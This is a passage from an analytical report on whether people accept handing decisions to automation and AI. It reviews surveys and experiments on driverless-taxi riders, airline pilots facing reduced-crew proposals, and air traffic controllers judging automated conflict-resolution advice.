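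In 2020, average support was 2.37 for autonomous surgery and 2.41 for driverless cars, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had also predicted that surgery would be more popular, because patients already leave it to someone else. They suggest that surgery is not really delegation in their sense, because patients have little choice about it and can't take over halfway through. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the prediction had failed, and it leaves a theory that applies to few tasks besides driving.

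Differences between states also don't settle whether familiarity makes people more or less supportive. People in the ten states with the most car manufacturing were less supportive of driverless cars, but people in the ten states with the most healthcare employment were more supportive of autonomous surgery. Car workers may have been worried about their jobs, and most residents of these states work in neither industry.

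### Supporting a technology and using it

The study's other evidence for "contempt" is that people supported driverless cars more than they wanted to ride in them. In 2020, average support was 2.41 and average willingness to ride was 2.19. A similar gap appeared for surgery, which almost none of the respondents had ever performed, so experience of doing the task cannot be the general cause. Personal risk is a simpler explanation, since a person can think driverless cars would be good for the country and still prefer that someone else try them first.

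The gap between supporting driverless cars and being willing to ride in one was about 10 percentage points whether or not people had used ride-hailing. Across all the groups that had used it, about 64% supported driverless cars and 54% would ride in one. Among people who had never used it, the figures were 42% and 32%.

For weapons, the order was reversed, with average support higher for using them in a mission of high importance to national security (2.31) than for developing them (2.03). Few respondents would have been near such a mission, and the question included a good reason for using the weapons.

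Recent surveys suggest that many people who would try a driverless taxi, or take one because it was cheaper, would still prefer a human driver. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of 1,542 US adults were unlikely to try one if it was available to them, which leaves a large minority who might. But if cost and convenience were equal, only 9% of the 1,002 adults YouGov surveyed in August 2025 would choose a driverless taxi, while 78% would choose one with a human driver.

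YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it.

### People who have ridden in a driverless car

Horowitz and colleagues had to ask people to imagine driverless cars. Waymo and its competitors have since made it possible to survey people who have ridden in one. The car decides every turn and stop during the ride, so these passengers have delegated decisions on which their own safety depends.

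The largest comparison, in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, uses a survey of 8,567 US adults that a university transport research center ran in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a driverless car. Of these riders, 72% would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a similar contrast in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, where 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable.

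The share of respondents who said they had ridden in a driverless car was 5% in the Pew survey, 7% in the university survey and 10% in a Gallup poll from October 2025. Some of them may have counted a ride in a friend's car that only had driver assistance.

Batur and Pendyala write that nothing matters more for comfort with driverless cars than first-hand experience. In their data, having ridden in one predicts comfort better than age, education or income does. But people who were already comfortable with driverless cars were surely more likely to ride in one. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would need to be about eight times as likely as everyone else to have taken a ride (roughly 20% against 2.6%).

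There were differences of that size in the same survey. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in a driverless car as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Since comfort probably affects the decision to ride more directly than age or education does, selection alone could, but need not, account for the whole gap.

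Riders' own accounts suggest that both prior trust and the ride itself matter. J.D. Power (2023), a market-research company, surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had either ridden in a driverless taxi or seen one. According to ITS Digest, 51% of the riders said they kept the high level of trust they already had, while 47% said they gained trust during the ride. The ride may well have increased trust in the second group, although people do not always remember accurately how they felt before.

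*Acceptance and Trust* (2023) reports an experiment that measured trust before and after 31 drivers first used a commercially available automated car in real traffic, so the comparison did not rely on memory. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and their mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. Selection cannot explain the change, because both measurements covered the same people. But the second measurement followed a first drive, when the experience was still new, and the drivers were at the wheel rather than in the back seat. Months of use, including some failures, could have a different effect.

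Longer experience with simpler automation seems to matter less. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed a survey of 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in certain conditions, such as on motorways, but need the driver to take over when asked. Drivers who had used more driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping or automatic braking, were only slightly more willing to use such a car. It mattered much more whether they expected the car to be useful and enjoyable, and whether people close to them would approve. The analysis may understate the role of experience because it accounts separately for expected usefulness. If using lane keeping convinces people that automation is useful, the model will attribute most of that effect to usefulness rather than experience.

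### Opinion in cities with driverless taxis

Comparing opinion in cities with and without driverless taxis is a useful check on comparisons of riders and non-riders, because people choose whether to ride in the taxis but have less choice about whether the taxis operate where they live.

J.D. Power (2024) found that confidence in riding in a fully automated car was 76% among people who had ridden in a driverless taxi, 34% among non-riders in cities with these taxis, and 20% among members of the general public who had never ridden in one. The gap between the two groups of non-riders is smaller than the gap between riders and non-riders, but more informative. The keenest residents of these cities had presumably already become riders, which should have left the remaining non-riders warier than average, yet they were more confident than the general public. However, companies choose where to launch,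 and people in San Francisco or Phoenix may have been more open to the technology from the start.

The same problem affects the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market-research survey of more than 3,000 US consumers. According to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, 52% of people in areas Waymo serves thought driverless taxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Even in Waymo's areas, only 30% of parents would let their children ride in one, and elsewhere 12% would.

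In San Francisco, support for allowing driverless taxis rose from 44% of voters in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Both polls covered the same city, so differences between places cannot explain the change. The second poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the 23-point rise is too large to be due to chance. The question was about allowing the taxis, which is closer to giving AI the authority to decide than a question about comfort would be.

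GrowSF, a local political group that favours driverless taxis, attributes the rise in support to growing familiarity and the cars' safety record in its article on the poll, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). But driverless taxis were already on the streets at the time of the first poll in 2023, so it did not measure opinion before they arrived. GrowSF also says that incidents involving Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, had added to people's doubts, so support in the first poll may have been unusually low.

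A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll found less enthusiasm. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% were negative, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. GrowSF's published results show no mixed-feelings category, and many of the people who "somewhat support" driverless taxis in its poll might have chosen that option if they could.

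Opinion of driverless cars seems to have improved in San Francisco but not nationally. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who would own or lease a driverless car was 19% both times, while the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (June 2026) also found that confidence was not keeping up with awareness. These national figures should have improved if opinion had softened everywhere as the technology matured. Local experience is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the national questions were about safety and ownership rather than whether to allow driverless cars.

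People who live in a city with driverless taxis may still doubt that they are safe. *Rise of the Machines* (2026), from the USC Schaeffer Institute for Public Policy & Government Service, reports a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Only 9% rated driverless taxis as safe from accidents, compared with 12% for Uber and Lyft. The difference was not statistically significant, so residents may have been harsh on taxis in general. They were more positive about safety from harassment or crime, with 23% rating driverless taxis as safe and 17% Uber and Lyft. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year. They were disproportionately young and educated, much like users of Uber and Lyft, which is another reason to doubt that ride-hailing itself makes people favour driverless cars.

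*From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people in Wuhan, China, where driverless taxis are in regular service. Over 70% of respondents agreed that the rides were comfortable and more than 65% felt reassured during them, but the online part of the survey had only 211 responses. Toronto could provide a better test of how experience affects opinion, because pollsters surveyed residents before any driverless service began there. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that residents would let Waymo test its cars in the city only with a human driver behind the wheel.

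### Keeping a way to take over

In the survey that Batur and Pendyala analysed, people who had ridden in driverless cars were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But about three-quarters of all adults wanted to be able to take over a driverless car manually if something went wrong, and riders were as likely to want this as everyone else. Riders were also as likely to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

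Riders may therefore trust the car more without being any more willing to give up the power to override it. But passengers in driverless taxis are not allowed to take the wheel, so many riders must have accepted less control on a trip than they ask for in a survey. Perhaps they were thinking of a car they would own when they answered, or perhaps they would like an override but don't mind doing without one on a short ride.

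## Airline pilots and the proposal to fly with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have a plan to fly large airliners with fewer than two pilots at the controls, and most of the pilots who have answered a survey about it are opposed. An airline captain may have supervised an autopilot for thousands of hours, while a passenger in a driverless taxi may have taken only a few rides. If long experience with automation made people willing to give it more authority, airline pilots should be among the first to support the plan.

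### What the aircraft would do without a second pilot

The proposal has two versions. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one sleeps during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, the plane has only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on every jet airliner.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the cruise proposal in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the version they tested, one pilot would be alone for 150 minutes, including the time the other needs to wake up fully and be briefed. Pilots may already nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies alone.

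The pilot on duty would still decide where to divert or how to avoid a storm, but automation would take over parts of the sleeping colleague's job. Sensors would monitor the pilot for signs of illness or sleep. If they detected any, the aircraft would wake the colleague and keep itself stable until help arrived. Software would guide the pilot through faults and check some of the pilot's actions. Rutten and colleagues also assume that the aircraft would have the authority to act by itself in two kinds of emergency. It would start an emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure, and it would steer away from other aircraft.

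If the only pilot on a single-pilot flight collapsed, there would be no colleague to wake, so the aircraft or an operator on the ground would have to choose an airport and land there. A pilot who accepts single-pilot flights has therefore agreed to much more delegation, at least in an emergency, than one who accepts the cruise proposal, which involves fairly little.

### Why European regulators are not convinced

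EASA concluded in 2025 that the research could not sufficiently show that the cruise proposal, with present cockpits, would be as safe as flying with two pilots. It did not conclude that the proposal would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not judge several of the planned systems because the manufacturers had not supplied details. EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

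Simulator experiments partly support the worries, although at least one had few participants. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In another, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport during a medical emergency, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. More reassuringly, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as without one, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test left out the hardest case.

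Some of a second pilot's routine work is easy to overlook and hard to automate. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacity, and no technology that could check all of a pilot's decisions. A colleague who has been asleep is a poor substitute for a second pilot on duty, because people can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Toilet breaks are also a problem, since healthy pilots need one about every two hours on average and the pilot on duty would have to stay strapped in for two and a half.

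EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It may reconsider smaller crews later if experience on those flights shows that the technology improves safety.

### What 125 pilots said about the proposals

In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) asked 125 active, former and trainee pilots how willing they were to fly under each proposal. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 2.12 for the cruise proposal, 1.59 for single-pilot flights and 1.85 combined. Overall, 101 of the 125 (80.8%) rejected smaller crews.

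If the pilots were a random sample of their profession, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 74% to 88%. But they volunteered to fill in an online questionnaire, and pilots with strong objections may have been more eager to do so, which could inflate the measured opposition. Self-selection is less likely to explain the gap between the two proposals, because the same pilots rated both.

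In their written answers, pilots worried most about emergencies and about losing the checks two pilots make on each other. Many described automation as useful support but no replacement for a colleague. Some would accept the cruise proposal under conditions such as highly reliable automation and effective support from the ground.

The table shows how acceptance of smaller crews varied with four other variables the researchers measured. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published correlations and the sample size.

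| Measure | Correlation with acceptance | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in automation | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.47 | Under 0.001 |
| Age | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 | 0.021 |
| Flight experience | −0.085 | −0.26 to 0.09 | 0.345 |
| Job insecurity | −0.07 | −0.25 to 0.10 | 0.420 |

Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting of proposals to fly with fewer pilots, but trust accounts for only about 10% of the variation in acceptance. A pilot can trust the autopilot completely and still want a colleague in the cockpit. It is also unclear whether trust leads to acceptance, because pilots who dislike the proposals for other reasons may rate automation more harshly.

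If flight experience and acceptance were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would turn up by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.345), but this doesn't show that experience makes no difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.09, which rules out a strong tendency for acceptance to rise with experience. But a correlation of −0.26 would be slightly stronger than the one found for age, so experienced pilots could well be less accepting than beginners. If the true correlation were −0.15, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about three times in five.

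Age could also be distorting this result. If age and experience had a correlation of 0.7 in this sample, comparing pilots of the same age would change the correlation for experience from −0.085 to about +0.09. Both figures are small, but they have opposite signs, and Kranich and colleagues report only the one that isn't adjusted for age. Their method would also miss a pattern in which acceptance rises early in a career and falls later.

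Kranich and colleagues found no significant link between pilots' job insecurity and their opposition to smaller crews. This is weak evidence against the common suspicion that pilots oppose the plan to protect their jobs. The questions about job insecurity were only moderately consistent with one another, even after one was dropped, and poor measurement makes real links look weaker. A pilot might also oppose the plan for the sake of the profession without feeling personally at risk.

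The researchers conclude that pilots' acceptance depends mainly on how safe they think the proposals are, rather than on their careers. The written answers make this plausible, but the researchers report no statistical test of perceived safety. Non-significant results for experience and job insecurity do not show that safety is what matters.

### Flight hours and hours with automation

Even a precise result for flight experience would be weak evidence about experience with automation. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline in 1998 and measured the two separately. They received 562 usable answers. Captains had 62% more flight hours than first officers (14,718 against 9,080), but only 16% more hours in automated aircraft (3,251 against 2,814). Using flight hours as a stand-in for automation experience would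 have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups at that airline.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation and more confident that they could manage it. Pilots with more total flight hours did not show the same pattern and were, if anything, more worried about accidentally flying through an assigned altitude in an automated aircraft.

Hutchins and colleagues took this as a sign that attitudes change with use. But they surveyed pilots at only one point in time, and only about a fifth of the pilots responded. Pilots can also apply to fly a different type of aircraft, so some who disliked the 757's automation may have switched before the survey.

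Most of the questions came from an older study, done when people were arguing about whether two pilots could do the work of three. Newly automated airliners could be flown without a flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on crews at two US airlines over three years as they flew the Boeing 757, which replaced many dials with computer screens. By the second round of questions, half the pilots had flown it for at least 1,100 hours. They were enthusiastic about flying the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage a flight. Wiener's slides on the findings, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, listed the choice between two and three pilots as still at issue.

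The clearest change was in the attitude pilots brought to training. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) studied 147 Continental Airlines pilots starting training on the 757 in the 1990s. They began with a far more positive view of automation, and much less apprehension about the training, than pilots in the earlier field studies. Most had never flown this kind of cockpit, so they could not have formed this view by flying one. The researchers think that automation had by then proved itself to a sceptical profession. They also credit high spirits at an airline recovering from bankruptcy, and two popular managers.

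The Continental pilots still feared losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look out of the window. Some doctors now similarly fear losing their skills to AI.

The pilots in the 1998 survey had a median of 2,570 hours on their aircraft, compared with 1,100 for Wiener's pilots, but their attitudes were only slightly more positive. A follow-up draft, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, calls this stability astonishing. In interviews with pilots who were about to move to the Airbus A320, those who had flown automated aircraft expressed the same concerns as those who never had. The draft suggests that both groups may have been repeating what pilots generally say about automation. If so, a survey of pilots partly measures the culture of the profession, and individual experience will seem to matter less than it does.

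This could also apply to the survey by Kranich and colleagues. Pilots' unions have campaigned against smaller crews since at least 2024, so some respondents' answers may reflect the unions' position as well as their own experience in the cockpit. The older surveys also did not measure whether pilots would hand over decisions. They show that pilots with more hours in automated aircraft tend to be more comfortable with them, but not that these pilots would agree to fly alone.

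### Pilots on AI

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports what 220 pilots said about AI between November 2024 and August 2025. About three-quarters were airline captains or first officers, and 40% had more than 10,000 flight hours. The table groups their answers.

| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% |
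| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Confident that AI systems are safe and reliable | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay informed | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The article's own summary is more positive than the pilots' answers because it often counts neutral answers as positive. For example, it reports that 73% of pilots believe AI can make accurate, timely decisions, but only 35% expressed confidence and about 38% were neutral.

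Like the general public, pilots were much more willing to accept help from AI than to let it decide. Half trusted it to assist them, but only a quarter would trust it to prevent a mistake without their intervention, which was the question closest to letting AI decide. Almost all wanted to be able to override it. Wanting an override is compatible with conditional autonomy, since a pilot could let AI act first and keep a veto.

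The pilots may not all have had the same technology in mind. The survey introduced AI with the example of a system that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, and only 61% of respondents saw a clear distinction between AI and ordinary automation. Miller and colleagues recount that pilots did not fully trust the first version of this warning system, which could detect terrain directly below but not a mountain ahead. Their caution was justified, and engineers later fixed the fault. Miller and colleagues also recorded flight hours but report only overall results for trust, so the survey does not show whether trust varied with experience.

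*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports in-depth interviews with three test pilots and a former airline pilot, who had 9,230 flight hours on average. All four were open to AI in principle and could imagine it diagnosing faults or suggesting what to do in a complicated situation. One said that "if everything goes as planned, flight automation is a dream", but that the trouble starts when plans change and the automation cannot keep up.

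The same pilot wanted to be involved before the aircraft did anything automatically, which amounts to required approval, not just a veto. Another, a test pilot with a background in fighters, recalled engineers proposing that an aircraft should refuse to enter a forbidden area. The pilot had objected that it should warn the crew but never stop them, because the mission might lie inside. The example fits a military flight better than a passenger flight, but the point applies more widely. A rule that is right nearly every time can still be wrong on a particular flight, and the pilot wants to be able to break it.

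The four also doubted that AI could understand complex situations well enough to be of much use. AI has improved so much since 2021 that these doubts may be out of date. Their views about authority are probably less dated, because they are based on the pilot's responsibility for the flight as well as on what the software can do.

### The unions' case for two pilots

Pilots' unions base their argument on that responsibility. The European Cockpit Association's (ECA) *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* explains that international and European rules make the captain the final authority on a flight and allow departures from normal procedure in an emergency. In December 2025, ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) applied this principle to AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* argues that as long as pilots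 are accountable for the outcome, they must have a matching degree of control. In their view, AI should offer options and explain how it selected them, while the pilot should choose among them, start any action and be able to override any automation that receives input from the AI.

Clear liability matters partly for fairness, because it would be wrong to blame pilots for a decision they could not prevent, but it may also affect safety. If a pilot and an AI share a decision and nobody knows who is liable, the pilot may do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards instead of what is best for the flight. For example, a captain who thinks the AI has picked the wrong runway might follow it anyway, knowing that an investigator would ask why they overruled it.

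One possible response is to shift accountability to the aircraft manufacturer, which could accept liability for its automation, as the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot program did for its AI. Pilots might reply that a manufacturer can pay compensation but is not on the plane, and that someone on board still has to deal with whatever its engineers failed to foresee.

An unconscious pilot is a harder problem for the unions, because that pilot cannot choose between options or override anything. Their solution is a second pilot, who can take over, catch a mistake or notice that something is wrong with the person in the other seat. The unions need this argument about safeguards because a single captain with complete authority over the machine would satisfy their argument about accountability. In a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, IFALPA accepts that automation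 can make a two-pilot flight safer but denies that it can make up for a missing pilot. The ECA's slogan is "One Means None", and *RCO Update* (2025), from ALPA, the main union of US airline pilots, also calls the second pilot an essential layer of safety.

The simulator pilot who chose the wrong airport illustrates what they mean. But one case is not enough to establish how often a lone pilot would make such a mistake, or how often two pilots do. The unions also have an interest in how many pilots airlines employ, which is a reason to check their claims. On the cruise proposal, EASA's researchers, who do not represent pilots, reached a similar conclusion about the current technology.

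### The case for smaller crews

Supporters of smaller crews can point out that crews have been shrinking for decades. Early airliners carried up to five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, and better equipment made each of these jobs unnecessary. Fighter jets, air taxis and some light cargo flights already operate with one pilot. Manufacturers argue that automation already performs most of the tasks during a quiet cruise, so a second person mainly watches it.

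The earlier removal of navigators and flight engineers supports the proposal less than it seems to, because they had separate jobs that machines could take over. Removing the second pilot would leave no one on board who could replace the first.

Supporters also argue that taking tasks away from humans could prevent some accidents. Miller and colleagues cite research that attributes at least 80% of US airline accidents to human error. But accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot corrected a colleague's error or dealt with a malfunction, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

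The original motive for flying with fewer pilots was to save money. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, put the cost of crews at up to 13% of an airline's operating costs, excluding fuel. On a typical airliner with three cabin crew, the two pilots account for about two-thirds of that. Removing one pilot would save at most about 4% of non-fuel operating costs, and less once the airline had paid for new equipment and ground staff. That saving is still attractive in an industry that made $7.54 in profit per passenger in 2017.

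A large US airline needs 12 to 13 pilots per aircraft on average, so smaller crews could also ease a pilot shortage. Stewart and Harris quote a 2014 forecast that the United States would be 35,000 pilots short by 2031.

These savings would come mainly from single-pilot flights. The cruise proposal, which pilots mind less, could reduce the number of pilots on long flights that now carry a relief crew, but only if regulators let pilots stay on duty for longer. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators would allow this and therefore expected no such savings for now.

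### What passengers would accept

Passengers face the same physical risk as pilots, but they have never controlled the flight, so they would lose no authority if it had fewer pilots. Their tickets may also be cheaper.

Stewart and Harris held four discussion groups in Britain with 18 people, who took about three return flights a year on average. At the end, nine said they would fly with a single pilot, six would not and three were unsure. The groups were small, young and mostly female, so the even split is weak evidence of what passengers in general think. Even people who said yes had often spent the discussion listing their worries. Every group brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, and several people feared that a lone pilot might have a heart attack.

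Some passengers were more willing to fly with fewer pilots if the ticket was cheaper or the flight was short. One said that good meals and a reclining chair would ease their safety concerns. In a follow-up survey, Stewart and Harris found that attitudes fell into three groups: those about the pilot's state, those about trust in the technology, and those about ticket price and the airline's reputation. Passengers' answers on these could predict with some accuracy whether they would fly.

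Older surveys asked Americans about aircraft with no pilot at all. Stewart and Harris report that in a 2003 survey, 10.5% of respondents were prepared to fly on one as passengers, while about half thought the technology acceptable for cargo. In another survey in 2015, 34.8% said they would more likely than not be willing to fly on one. The wording and the samples differed, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Hardly anyone had flown on an airliner without a pilot, so personal experience cannot have caused the rise.

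Given a choice of arrangements, passengers liked two pilots best, then one pilot with support from the ground, then no pilot. People in the British groups also felt better about a single pilot if someone on the ground could take control. Many distrusted computers but were comfortable with a computer that a person was operating, even from hundreds of miles away. They still wondered what would happen if the connection failed.

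## Air traffic controllers and other aviation staff

Air traffic controllers also make decisions that many lives depend on, but their experience with automation differs from pilots'. An autopilot flies the aircraft, while a controller's software mostly supplies information.

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same height on paths that will soon cross. The controller must keep them at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller chooses which aircraft to move and how much to change its direction, speed or height. Several solutions may be equally safe for these two aircraft, but one may burn more fuel and another may send one of them towards a third aircraft. Software would only be an adviser if the controller had to approve its solution, but it would hold decision authority if it sent the instruction to the pilots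 itself, even if the controller could step in.

No existing system automates decisions about how to resolve conflicts between aircraft, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Controllers' tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but do not suggest what to do about them. A controller may therefore have used automated tools for twenty years without working with one that makes these decisions. To study how controllers would react to such a system, researchers have to put them in a simulator or ask them to imagine it.

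### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Several attempts to introduce software that recommends solutions have failed because controllers did not accept it. One possible reason is that the software solves problems differently from people. It might always pick the shortest route, for example, while a controller prefers to turn the aircraft away from each other. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's solution and the controller's own way of solving the problem.

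Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn that tested whether controllers would accept a machine's advice if it perfectly matched their own solutions. The participants were 16 volunteers from the control centre at Shannon, Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training. The group was fairly junior, with between zero and ten years of experience and an average of 2.5.

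In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. The researchers had made these from four originals, which they rotated and relabelled so that nobody would recognise the repeats. In the fourth week, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice actually copied the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half copied a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and if they rejected it, they could solve the conflict their own way.

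Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that matched their own solution and 56.6% of the advice that came from a colleague. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005), although all 512 responses came from the same 16 people. The controllers also responded about a second faster to matching advice.

Skilled people seem to refuse a machine's advice partly because they would have done something else. But that cannot be the only reason, because the controllers also rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256. (*MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project, gives 61.) They later told the researchers that they had not recognised these solutions as their own.

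The experiment cannot show whether controllers rejected good solutions because they thought a machine had produced them, since nobody received the same advice from a person. Controllers may dislike advice from anyone, or they may have changed their minds after the first week.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice when the airspace was busy and 57.0% when it was quiet. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully check the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate could reflect automation bias rather than well-founded trust.

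### Whether the machine was the problem

Westin, Borst and Hilburn then investigated why controllers had rejected their own solutions. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, they tested 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same conflict four times without help. Seven always turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, four always turned it to pass in front, and three did each twice.

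Controllers thus disagree with one another about good solutions, and some are inconsistent in their own choices. Westin's thesis adds that even controllers who kept to one broad strategy varied the details, such as whether to turn left or right. A controller who rejected a copy of their own solution may have wanted a slightly different turn that day. Westin and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "own" solutions in the first experiment were averages of what a controller had done on several occasions, rather than exact copies.

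Five experienced controllers took part in a direct test of whether the source of advice mattered. Some of the advice they received was labelled as coming from another controller and some as coming from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the test could hardly show a difference in acceptance between the two labels. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice labelled as human as slightly safer and more like their own solutions, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance rates in these experiments may overstate how much controllers agree with a machine.

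The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched and 12 of the 18 that did not. The difference is in the same direction as at Shannon, but a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

The experienced Swedish controllers, who had worked for 8.7 years on average, accepted 95% of the advice they received, compared with 72% among the trainees. If skill made people less willing to follow a machine, one would expect the trainees to accept more. But the groups were tiny and took part in different experiments, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

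It is debatable whether any of these rejections count as algorithm aversion. The researchers had told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. A controller who replaced one safe solution with another did not make a mistake and may have saved fuel.

The Shannon experiment also compared two kinds of conditional autonomy. In one, the software carried out its solution only if the controller approved it within 15 seconds. In the other, it carried out the solution after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. Westin found no difference in how controllers responded, but they usually pressed a button after five or six seconds, so the default rarely took effect. The result does not show that controllers would be equally happy with either arrangement in a real control room, where a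 busy controller might miss the deadline.

In all these experiments, controllers could reject any solution the system advised, so they kept the final decision. A later European project, MAHALO, tested advice from a machine-learning system. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were open to using the system but less enthusiastic about accepting all its solutions without inspecting them.

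### What aviation professionals would accept

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has asked aviation professionals about systems with much more authority. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the results of its online survey, which closed in January 2024. The 231 respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each from 1 to 7.

The table shows the average of the three ratings for each scenario.

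| What the AI does in the scenario | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| Controls the traffic in a sector alongside a human planner | 4.71 |
| Assigns crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| Breaks off a landing automatically | 4.46 |
| Recognises speech, but performs differently for different voices | 4.43 |
| Assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 |
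| Monitors a pilot's body to judge workload | 4.18 |
| Controls traffic until a cyberattack forces a person to take over | 3.62 |

Acceptance alone averaged 4.34 across the scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 7. Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint and describes the overall assessment as mildly positive, but the midpoint is 4, so the average professional was only slightly on the positive side of neutral.

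Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) found at least one scenario unacceptable, though the report's summary gives the share as two-thirds. The 74% figure can make respondents seem more opposed than they were, because each had eight chances to object. If 20% rejected each scenario and their objections were unrelated, 83% would reject at least one.

Two of the scenarios concern air traffic controllers, and respondents reacted to them very differently. In the first, set in 2035, a "Digital Executive" detects conflicts, chooses solutions and gives pilots their instructions by synthetic speech. A human colleague coordinates the traffic entering and leaving the sector. Although the AI has decision authority, 58% of those who answered would accept working with it and 20% would not. Fewer, 56%, trusted it to ensure safety as well as a human controller would.

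In the second scenario, AI has controlled the traffic for years, and human controllers step in only about once a year but practise in a simulator every three months. A cyberattack then disables the system on a busy day. Asked whether they accepted that they were ready to work without the AI, 49% of respondents answered negatively and 33% positively. Berlenga takes the low ratings as discomfort with AI replacing controllers, but respondents with great faith in the AI could also have answered no.

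The answers suggest that many aviation professionals could accept an AI that decides, but doubt that people could take over if it failed. That doubt is a serious objection to giving a machine full control with a human override as backup, because the override is only useful if someone still has the skill to use it. Respondents who objected to the second scenario often asked for regular manual practice, and one doubted that any amount of training would preserve the skill.

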